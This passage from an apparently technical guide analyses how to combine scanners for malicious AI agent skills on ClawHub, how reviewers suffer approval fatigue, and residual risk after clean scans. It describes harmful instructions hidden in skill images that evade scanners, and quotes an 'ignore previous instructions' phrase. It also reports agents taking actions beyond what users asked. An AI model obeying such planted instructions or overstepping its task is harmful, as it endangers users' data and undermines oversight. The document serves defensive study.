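Suppose the invented company adds a second scanner that, like its first, catches 90% of harmful skills and flags 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, both scanners miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful skills, so "any" catches 99%. "Any" also flags a harmless skill unless both scanners pass it, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. "All" catches 0.9², or 81%, of harmful skills, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05², or 0.25%.

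Now suppose that half of each scanner's misses are shared. Each scanner misses 10 of the 100 harmful skills, including 5 that both miss, so "any" catches only 95%. "All" now misses 15 harmful skills instead of 19. In the table, half of the false alarms are shared too, and the costs are the company's costs without reviewers (1,000 units for a miss and 20 for a wrongful block).

| Rule | Harmful skills caught | False alarms | Monthly cost |
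|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner | 90 | 495 | 19,900 |
| Any, independent errors | 99 | 965 | 20,300 |
| All, independent errors | 81 | 25 | 19,500 |
| Any, half of errors shared | 95 | 743 | 19,860 |
| All, half of errors shared | 85 | 248 | 19,960 |

The two rules cost almost the same because they differ only on skills that exactly one scanner flags. About 1.9% of those skills are harmful, just below the 2% at which blocking becomes worthwhile. A company that can only allow or block would gain almost nothing from the second scanner.

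It gains much more if it has good reviewers, because it can then block what both scanners flag, review what only one flags and allow the rest. This costs about 6,200 units a month if the scanners' errors are independent and 12,500 if half are shared, compared with about 15,600 for the single scanner with reviewers. Sharing half the errors removes about two-thirds of the saving.

Under the "any" rule, a malicious skill must get past every scanner, but under the "all" rule it only has to get past one. A scanner crash also matters more under "all", because if the operator counts it as "not flagged", the rule can't block anything until that scanner works again.

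### Why agreement can be weak evidence

If three scanners each had the company's error rates and made their errors independently, a majority vote would catch 97.2% of harmful skills and flag only 0.7% of harmless ones. Both rates would be better than a single scanner's.

When language models vote, their errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of the same accuracy. On all three of Kohli's main datasets, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

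The effective number of independent votes summarises this loss. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In the invented case, the company's two scanners have a correlation of 0.44 if they share half of their misses, which is close to what Kohli measured.

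Models from different companies still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five small, weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies, at 91.5% compared with 93.3%.

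Some shared errors come from how developers build the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. Adding a different type of judge may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the model from the previous section that returns a probability instead of writing an answer.

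These studies tested judgments about text, so their correlations may not carry over to malicious skills. But skill scanners can share a more basic weakness: they may all fail to check the part of the skill that contains the harmful content. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) hid harmful instructions in the images of 36 skill packages and ran five public scanners on them. No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the packages, and most of the alerts concerned material that was also in the clean versions. The scanners mainly read text and code, so five clean results are little better evidence that the images are safe than one clean result.

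Shared false alarms also make agreement between scanners weaker evidence that a skill is harmful. If both of the company's scanners flag a skill, the probability that it is harmful is 77% when their errors are independent, but only 26% when half of those errors are shared.

### Giving scanners different weights

A majority vote also gives every flag equal weight. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones from ClawHub that the researchers treated as harmless. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious skills and raised 4 false alarms. A scanner from the software company Sentry caught 98.4% and raised 937 false alarms.

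The likelihood ratio from the first section turns these rates into weights. A VirusTotal flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 216 and a Sentry flag by about 4. At a base rate of 1%, a skill flagged by VirusTotal is about 69% likely to be harmful, and one flagged by Sentry about 4%. The company should block on the VirusTotal flag and review on the Sentry one. A clean result from Sentry is stronger evidence of safety than one from VirusTotal, lowering the probability of harm to about 0.02% rather than 0.8%. VirusTotal's false-alarm rate probably looks lower here than it is, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

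If scanners make independent errors, the operator can multiply the scanners' likelihood ratios, or add the logarithms to get a weighted score. If the errors are shared, multiplying counts the same evidence twice. It is safer to measure what fraction of labelled skills are harmful for each combination of results. Three scanners with yes-or-no results produce only eight combinations, though the rare ones may have too few examples to give a reliable rate.

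More complex rules may not be worth the effort. Kohli found that weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates with a statistical model, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose among four voting rules, and it chose a plain majority on each of eight fact-checking datasets. They recommend comparing the rules on a small set of trusted examples before using one.

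### What ClawHub's scanners flag

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of three scanners for 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware in a skill's files. A static analyser looks for dangerous patterns in code and text. NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for risks in what the skill tells an agent to do, such as asking for more access than it needs.

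At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8%. Of these, 29,153 (81.9%) had a flag from only one scanner, and just 468 had flags from all three. Most of the disagreement comes from SkillSpector, which flagged almost half of all skills, while each of the others flagged fewer than 8%. SkillSpector accounts for 26,527 of the single flags. The three scanners agree more than chance would predict, since independent flagging at the same rates would have given about 167 skills with all three flags.

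The scanners also specialise, as the table shows when it groups the skills by ClawHub's final verdict.

| Final verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

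A language model, in almost every case OpenAI's GPT-5.5, sets these verdicts after reading the three scanners' results and information about the skill's source and moderation history. Nobody has published human labels to check the verdicts against. A VirusTotal flag may be the reason the model called a skill malicious, so the 72.8% is not VirusTotal's catch rate. SkillSpector also relies partly on a language model, so its agreement with the "suspicious" verdicts could partly reflect tendencies that language models share.

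Human-checked data support the idea that scanners specialise, at least for VirusTotal. Two security researchers confirmed the 703 real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the 609 that delivered malware, but only 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials. Cisco's scanner, with its language model switched on, caught 72.7% of those that stole credentials.

If ClawHub blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would remove more than half the marketplace and still miss 50 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict. Ignoring SkillSpector's flags would miss only two more of the 206 and avoid blocking 26,525 other skills. But ClawHub keeps suspicious skills available with a warning, and for 56.3% of those, SkillSpector was the only scanner to raise a flag. Its flags are a poor reason to block a skill but may justify a warning, so an operator can let different scanners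 trigger different verdicts.

### Letting a final judge decide

ClawHub's language model is an example of a final judge, and how well such a judge works depends on what it is allowed to change. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. In Cisco's scanner, the language model can add findings or make them more severe, but it can't remove any. Switching it on raised the catch rate from 36% to between 88% and 95%, depending on the model, and the false-alarm rate from 12.0% to about 17%. An "any" rule behaves the same way, because each new source of findings can only add flags.

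SkillSpector's language model adds findings too, but a later pass reviews every finding and drops those it can't confirm. The false-alarm rate fell from 17.3% to 7.0% with Qwen3.6, but rose to 22.2% with GPT-5.4. An operator who changes the model behind a judge therefore has to measure both error rates again.

A judge that can remove findings can also remove correct ones. Yang and colleagues traced 324 of 412 misses by AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, to cases where the scanner had detected the threat and then dismissed it. Adding another scanner would not have prevented these misses, because AI-Infra-Guard already had the evidence.

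More evidence can make a judge worse. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) gave the same system of language models different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Some versions received matches from a large set of malware rules, and some received a record of what happened when an agent tried the skill in a sandbox.

| Evidence | Malicious skills missed | False alarms |
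|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 26 | 21 |
| Contents and rule matches | 52 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 17 | 5 |
| All three | 12 | 5 |

Adding the rule matches alone doubled the misses. The rules came from general malware collections, so the judge may have passed skills with harmful written instructions because they triggered nothing serious. The sandbox record reduced both kinds of error. Adding the rule matches to that record seemed to help further, but the improvement was only five skills, too few to be sure of.

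### Looking at the surrounding project

Many false alarms come from checking a skill without taking its purpose into account. One skill in Yang and colleagues' tests makes phone calls for its user through a service called ClawCall. A scanner blocked the skill for sending a secret key to ClawCall, but ClawCall had issued the key, and the skill was using it to log in as normal.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, tested whether the surrounding software project could explain such flags. They collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub. SkillsDirectory flagged 6% of its skills, Skills.sh 23% and ClawHub 46.8%. These marketplaces carry different skills, but scanners also disagreed about the same skills. Five scanners had all examined 27,111 of the Skills.sh skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, and all five flagged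 only 33.

Counting projects instead of skills makes the problem look bigger. On Skills.sh, 19% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 46% of projects contained a flagged skill. This applies the "any" rule to skills instead of scanners, since one flagged skill is enough to count the whole project. If a scanner has a 5% chance of flagging each harmless skill, independently of the others, it will flag at least one skill in about 40% of harmless projects that contain ten skills.

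The researchers then took a random sample of skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3-based scanner had flagged. They had a language model compare 2,887 of them with the project's documentation and code, and only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious. If that result is even roughly right, agreement between the two scanners was very weak evidence of harm.

The 0.52% is the share of flagged skills that stayed suspicious, which is not the same as the share that are malicious. A case stayed suspicious only if the skill matched its project and the project looked suspicious and wasn't a security tool, so a malicious skill added to a respectable project would not have counted. The language model received at most three other files from each project, and only 100 lines of each. The sample also left out ClawHub, whose skills had no GitHub project to compare them with, so its results can't explain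 the 46.8%.

Two researchers manually reviewed 20 projects drawn at random from the flagged set, and judged all 18 that were still available to be harmless. The 95% interval for the true share of suspicious projects therefore runs from 0% to about 18%. This supports the view that most of the flags were false alarms, but the sample is too small to distinguish a true share of 0.5% from one of 10%. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a project that looks harmless and hide the malicious part elsewhere. They also found 121 skills in abandoned projects that an attacker could take over by registering the old owner's account name, and these skills would keep the project's good history.

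### When to add a scanner and when to add context

A new scanner is most useful if it inspects something the others can't, such as images or behaviour in a sandbox. Its overall catch rate matters less than what only it finds. The company can run a candidate for a month without acting on its results and have someone read a sample of the skills that only the candidate flags. If more than 2% of the sample is harmful, blocking such skills is worthwhile even without reviewers. With good reviewers, reviewing them is worthwhile if the share is above 0.33%.

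Adding context is the better choice when the scanners already flag most harmful items but also flag many harmless ones for reasons that the project or the user could explain. The project comparison cost Holzbauer and colleagues about one cent per skill, so checking all 585 of the company's flagged skills would cost about six dollars a month. But like the second stage of Claude Code's classifier, adding context can't recover anything that the scanners missed. An attacker can also write reassuring documentation, so when a project seems to explain a flag, the verdict should usually change from block to review rather than release.

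Whichever rule the operator chooses, each scanner's findings should stay visible under the combined verdict. Koc and colleagues describe two skills that ClawHub marks as suspicious. One controls a Roku TV device and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer, but it doesn't properly disclose that it also accepts commands through the messaging service Telegram. The other has a VirusTotal detection and contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions". A user might reasonably install the first after restricting who can send it commands, but should not install the second until someone has examined it.

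The operator also needs each scanner's separate result, because the combined verdict alone would hide a missing one. In the ClawHub data, VirusTotal had no result for 1,580 of the skills, and the overlap figures count these as not flagged. If the operator also records findings that a final judge dismissed, it can check whether the judge was right and try a different combining rule on past skills without rerunning every scanner.

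## Making the middle verdict work for the people who handle it

However the company combines its scanners, a person with limited time has to review some of the skills. If 5% of the 10,000 monthly skills get the middle verdict and each review takes ten minutes, the company needs 500 reviews, or about 83 hours of work, a month. That is about half of a full-time job, at roughly 24 skills every working day.

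### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

Suppose the reviewer has only 60 hours a month, enough for 360 skills. The other 140 stay in the queue, and 140 more join them each month. After six months, 840 skills are waiting, and a newly held skill waits about ten weeks for review. Budgeting exactly 83 hours wouldn't be enough either, because it would leave no time to clear the backlog from a busy month.

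The company can narrow the band of probabilities in which it reviews a skill. Under its cost formulas, the band runs from 0.33% to 14.3%, but reviews near either end save little. If the company reviews only skills where a review saves at least 9 units (45 minutes of staff time), the band shrinks to between 1.3% and 6.7%. It then releases every skill below the band and blocks every skill above it.

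Ranking the queue by expected saving does much the same without fixed limits, because the reviewer stops when time runs out. This suits a queue whose length changes from week to week. But skills near the bottom may never get reviewed, so the company needs a review deadline and a rule for skills that miss it.

That rule should depend on the probability of harm. If 6.5% of the 140 unreviewed skills are harmful, as in the company's earlier middle group, releasing them all would let in about 9 harmful skills, for a loss of about 9,100 units. Blocking them all would lose about 2,600. So at the deadline, the company should block every unreviewed skill unless its probability of harm is below the 2% threshold. Releasing everything would also give attackers a reason to flood the queue.

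The reviewer could instead spend about seven minutes on each skill and get through all 500. At the normal pace, the reviewer catches 90% of harmful skills but gets through only 360, and the rest are blocked. Under the company's costs, the faster review is better only if it still catches at least 85% of harmful skills.

Sending more items to review can let more harm through, as the simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* shows. The simulated reviewer judges the first 25 cases perfectly, and each further case lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions and allowed the rest without review, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The paper assumed this rate of fatigue and did not measure it in people.

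### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how closely people read permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text was changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

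The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of those. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few of the commands the classifier missed. They stopped 6 of the 116 it allowed, or 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. Adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

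Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop checking them closely. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session. Reducing the number of prompts would therefore not be enough to make them careful reviewers.

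In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design, but the figure suggests that they read plans and are willing to refuse them.

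Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison uses real work, but it covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't assign the modes at random, so the two groups may have involved different kinds of work.

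Anthropic sells the product it tested, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, which can make people less careful. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. In another study it describes, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Developers working on their own projects may well stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to stop more than six times as many to match the classifier.

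### What people can still add

A user who reads the prompt knows whether they agreed to an action, which a classifier can only estimate. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Such changes should be rare enough for someone to read each one properly, unlike the prompts in the study, which hid one dangerous command among many routine ones.

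Approval rates also leave out other kinds of supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites usage data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and 69% of the survey respondents said they stepped in while an agent was working. Interrupting can correct an agent that is drifting off course, but it can't undo a deletion that has already happened.

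People can also make much better decisions at the prompt itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. Unlike many coding prompts, these described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Participants also saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved a refusal.

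Whether people approved also depended on the kind of action. Of the people who decided on every action, 79% refused to let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Although the assigned task didn't include the call, many people would welcome it, so not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake.

Giving people fewer prompts did not improve their decisions. A second group decided on only 10 of the actions, because a model had already allowed the other 8. This group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the first group, but blocked 53.9% of the 7 unwanted actions, no more than the first group did.

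A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. Overall, this design blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. If an operator lets users write their own rules, most decisions will probably come back to those users as prompts.

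### Warnings that people heed

Browser warnings show that people don't ignore every interruption. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in 2013, and the table gives the share that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified site identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, because both browsers relied on a very accurate list of dangerous sites. Identity warnings often result from a badly configured server, so users had more reason to doubt them. A middle verdict has the same problem as identity warnings, because about 14 of every 15 skills in the company's queue are harmless (6.5% are harmful).

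Chrome users clicked through identity warnings twice as often as Firefox users, a 37-point gap that precision can't explain. Chrome blocked some important sites outright, which removed the warnings people were most likely to obey and might account for up to 15 points of the gap. Chrome also showed the same warning on every visit, while Firefox remembered a user's exceptions by default. The repeated warnings raised Chrome's count of ignored warnings and may have taught users to ignore new ones too.

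Medical software shows the effect of repetition more directly. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than a million reminders that 112 clinicians received about vaccines, screening and other care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline over the following months.

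These are associations, not experimental results, but they suggest that the number of warnings per decision matters more than the total amount of work. The company should put all of a skill's findings on one screen. It should also stop repeating findings a reviewer has dismissed, unless the relevant part of the skill has changed.

Past experience strongly affects how people respond to warnings, even specific ones. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of the alerts overall, but the rate was 96% when the patient had no earlier use of such a drug on record and 40% when the patient did. An earlier dose without trouble is real evidence about that patient, but a harmless command is weaker evidence about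 the next one, which may contain different instructions.

### What to put in the warning

Many approval prompts give people little to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the paper analysed, 31 involved prompts that didn't tell users enough to make an informed decision.

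A usable warning includes the specific finding, its possible consequence, what the reader should check, and a safer option. A warning for an invented skill that formats invoices might read as follows.

| Part | Text of the warning |
|---|---|
| Finding | The file setup.py downloads a program from a website outside the company and runs it. |
| Possible consequence | The program could copy passwords stored on your computer, and the website's owner could change it after this review. |
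| What to check | Does the documentation explain the download? Does the skill's author control the website? |
| Safer option | Use the skill in the sandbox, which has no stored passwords, until someone has checked the program. |

The finding belongs in the main text of the warning, because few people open a link to read more. In Akhawe and Felt's data, users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings. Chrome named the specific problem in the warning, and the click-through rate ranged from 57% for an expired certificate to 82% for an untrusted issuer. Firefox didn't name the problem until a second dialog, where the confirmation rate was above 80% for all the common problems.

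Stating the consequence spares the reader from working out what a command does and lets them weigh the severity of the harm separately from its likelihood. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone, because practitioners use this to decide how closely to look at it.

A warning should give the reader something they can check. Two-thirds of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. A warning about an agent's action should therefore show the user's original request next to the action, so the reader can easily compare them.

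A safer option matters because people usually want to get on with their work, and a refusal alone gives them no way to continue. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports that browser warnings designed to steer users towards the safe choice greatly increased the number who took it, although few understood the threat. The safer option can also be an edited version of the same action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can let a person edit an action's details before it runs.

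Extra confirmation steps are a poor substitute for these details. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, but Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. Better wording also has limits when a warning appears too often. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that clinicians override up to 90% of these alerts, even though the alerts describe the interaction and its possible harm and often recommend what to do.

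### Signs that review has stopped working

Near-total approval is the most visible sign, but the company has to compare it with the rate it would expect. If 6.5% of the queue is harmful, reviewers who catch 90% of harmful skills and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones will release about 89% of what they see. Reviewers who catch 13.6% and wrongly block 3% will release about 96%. If the rate rises from 89% to 96%, the company needs to find out why. The reviewers may have stopped reading, or the queue may contain fewer harmful skills than before.

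Reading a sample of the approvals can show whether the warnings are poor or reviewers are ignoring good ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In one study, they overrode 81% of drug-allergy alerts for outpatients, and experts judged 94% of those overrides appropriate. In another, they overrode 78% of alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems, but only 29% of those overrides were appropriate. The override rates were similar, but the difference in appropriateness suggests that the allergy alerts were poor and that clinicians were ignoring good dose alerts.

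Decision times can fall because reviewers have gained experience or because they have stopped reading. In Akhawe and Felt's study, 47% of the people who clicked through an identity warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. The company should look at decision times for long and complicated skills separately, because reviewers who approve those as quickly as short ones are probably not reading them.

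Growth in standing exemptions is harder to see, because exempted actions don't appear in the approval figures. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. An operator should therefore count the actions that skip review as well as those that reviewers approve. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

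People's own accounts of how carefully they review are not a reliable check. In the same survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, but 34% said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

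The company can test its reviewers by planting skills it knows are harmful, with a safeguard that prevents their release whatever the reviewer decides. Twenty such skills take a little over three hours to review. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful skills would miss six or more of the 20 only about 1% of the time, so six misses would be strong evidence of a problem. If better warnings and a shorter queue don't fix it, the company should stop relying on review. It can then block everything above its single threshold of 2%, or let people use the doubtful skills only in a sandbox.

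## What a clean result shows and what it leaves open

Reviewers see only the skills that a scanner flags. The invented company's check passes another 9,415 skills each month, which go straight to users, and 10 of those are harmful. A clean result makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out, and an operator can calculate the remaining risk.

### Calculating the residual risk

Harmful and harmless skills can both come back clean. Harmful ones do so at a rate equal to the miss rate, and harmless ones at a rate equal to the specificity. Bayes' rule combines the two:

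odds of harm after a clean result = odds of harm before × (miss rate / specificity)

For the company's check, a clean result multiplies the odds that a skill is harmful by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The odds fall from 1 to 99 to 0.105 to 99, which is a probability of about 0.11%, the same as counting 10 harmful skills among the 9,415 with clean results.

Real scanners can be much weaker. In an audit described below, a ClawHub scanner based on a language model had a sensitivity of 61.06% and a specificity of 81.28%. It missed 38.94% of harmful skills, so a clean result multiplies the odds that a skill is harmful by 0.3894/0.8128, or about 0.48. If 1% of skills are harmful, a clean result lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.48%. That is a reduction of about half, compared with about nine-tenths for the company's check.

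The risk that remains after a clean result depends far more on the miss rate than on the false-alarm rate. If the ClawHub scanner raised no false alarms, the risk would fall only from 0.48% to 0.39%. If it instead missed half as many harmful skills, the risk would fall to 0.24%. A vendor that publishes only a low false-alarm rate therefore tells its customers very little about this risk.

A clean result doesn't always justify the verdict "allow" either. Under the company's costs, it is worth having a good reviewer check a skill when its probability of harm is above 0.33%. A skill that the ClawHub scanner passed would still exceed that threshold, so the company should in principle review its clean skills as well. Reviewing about 8,100 of them a month would take 1,350 hours, so a better check would be more practical.

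### How risk adds up over many items

Few people install only one skill. If n items each have a residual risk r, and they are harmful or harmless independently of each other, then

chance of at least one harmful item = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each of fifty skills still has a 0.48% chance of being harmful after a clean scan, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 21%. For fifty unscanned skills, it would be 39%.

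The result depends heavily on the base rate, which the company doesn't control. In February 2026, the security company Snyk confirmed that 76 of 3,984 skills, or about 1.9%, were malicious, according to VentureBeat. The table includes that rate alongside three of the base rates from the first section and assumes that each scanner's error rates stay the same.

| Base rate | One clean skill, company's check | Fifty clean skills, company's check | One clean skill, ClawHub scanner | Fifty clean skills, ClawHub scanner |
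|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.02% | 0.8% | 0.08% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 5% | 0.48% | 21% |
| 1.9% | 0.20% | 10% | 0.92% | 37% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 73% | 10.7% | 99.7% |

An operator can also use the formula to work out how many skills to install for a given level of risk. At a 1% base rate, an operator who wants to keep the chance of installing at least one harmful skill below 5% can install up to 10 skills that the ClawHub scanner has passed, or up to 48 that the company's check has passed.

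The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the skills are independent. Suppose the fifty skills are really five skills, each published under ten names. The chance of at least one harmful skill falls from 21% to 2.4%, because there are only five separate chances of getting one. But if one of the five is harmful, the user has ten harmful skills instead of one. The average number of harmful skills is 0.24 either way, so an operator can estimate total losses without assuming independence.

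Risk adds up faster across an agent's actions than across skills, because an agent can take hundreds of actions in a day. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions goes beyond what its user wanted, and a classifier checks them with the error rates that Anthropic measured for Claude Code on its own staff's work (17% missed, 0.4% false alarms). Each allowed action then has a 0.017% chance of being an overstep. Over 1,000 allowed actions, the chance of at least one overstep is about 16%.

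### An audit of ClawHub's scanners

The 61.06% and 81.28% come from *After the Party*, in which Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared ClawHub's three scanners with human judgment. They began with 61,990 skills that had a result from every scanner. They kept only those whose current version matched, file for file, a copy they had archived in March 2026, so that the annotators would judge exactly what was on the site. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of the 276 remaining skills, and none had flagged the other 154.

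The researchers sampled 80 of the flagged skills and 100 of the unflagged ones, making sure to include rare combinations of flags. They weighted each sampled skill by the number of skills it represented. Two annotators, with seven and five years of experience, labelled all 180 without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided 69 of the 180 deserved a flag.

The table gives each scanner's rates with 95% intervals. The last column, which is not from the study, applies these rates to a 1% base rate.

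| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (53–70%) | 81.28% (76–87%) | 0.48% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (17–27%) | 95.38% (92–99%) | 0.82% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19–31%) | 84.54% (81–88%) | 0.89% |

A clean result from static analysis or VirusTotal barely lowers the risk from 1%. The figure for the language model is uncertain. The residual risk would be 0.35% if both of its rates were at the favourable ends of their intervals, and 0.62% if both were at the unfavourable ends.

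The annotators would have flagged 24.16% by weight of the skills that no scanner had flagged, or about 37 of the 154. They flagged a skill if they saw a definite concern that warranted human review, for instance about privacy or money. Many such skills have no malicious author, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of ClawHub's clean skills are malicious. It also applies only to the pool of 276, which is less than half a percent of the skills the researchers started with. A skill could enter the pool only if it was already on ClawHub in March and hadn't changed since, so the pool may differ from the rest of the registry.

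The published rates imply that about 39% of the pool warranted review. A clean result from the language model roughly halves the odds there too, leaving a risk of about 23%. A clean result from the same scanner can therefore leave a risk of 23% in one collection and 0.48% in another. The 24.16% for skills that all three scanners passed is no lower than the 23% for the language model alone, so in this small sample the other two clean results added no reassurance.

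The 0.48% is an illustration, because it combines a sensitivity for the annotators' broad category of concerns with a base rate for malicious skills. A scanner may do much better on the narrower category. VirusTotal caught 25% of the skills that worried these annotators, but 99% of the malware-delivering skills in *MalSkillBench*. An operator needs to measure the base rate and the miss rate under the same definition of harm.

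Users can seldom rely on each other's feedback to make up for a weak scan. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills whose text they could read, 85.06% contained signs of a privileged capability, such as running commands or using the network.

### What a test with no failures can show

A check that lets nothing harmful through in testing has an observed miss rate of zero, but its true miss rate is probably higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is the highest p for which that chance is still at least 5%, which is about 3/n.

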